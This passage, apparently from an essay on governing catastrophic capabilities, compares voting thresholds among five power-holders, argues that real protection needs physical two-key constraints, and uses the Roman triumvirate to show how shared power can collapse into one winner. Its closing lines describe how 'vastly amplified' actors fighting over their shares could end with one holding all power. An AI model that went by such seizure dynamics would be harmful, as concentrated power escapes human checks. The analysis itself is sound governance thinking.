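The same five people are about 48 times less likely to cause the disaster if three of them have to agree than if any one can act alone. Requiring all five to agree makes the disaster very unlikely, but it also means they will often miss a chance to do good. That is usually acceptable, because they can reconsider a refusal next year. In an emergency they might not get another chance, so requiring three would be safer then. If all five share a blind spot, none of these rules will help much.

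This protection requires that each person be physically unable to act without the others, like missile officers who have to turn two keys at the same time. Votes alone don't provide it. Five people who each have their own laboratory and have only promised to consult each other belong in the top row of the table, because each can still act alone.

The strongest objection to divided power is that it may not last. Each person with a share has reason to fear that the others will try to take the rest, and the least cautious may gain an advantage by moving first. Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar began sharing control of Rome in about 60 BC. Crassus died in 53, and four years later the other two were at war. If vastly amplified people fought over their shares in the same way, whoever was best at fighting could end up with all the power.
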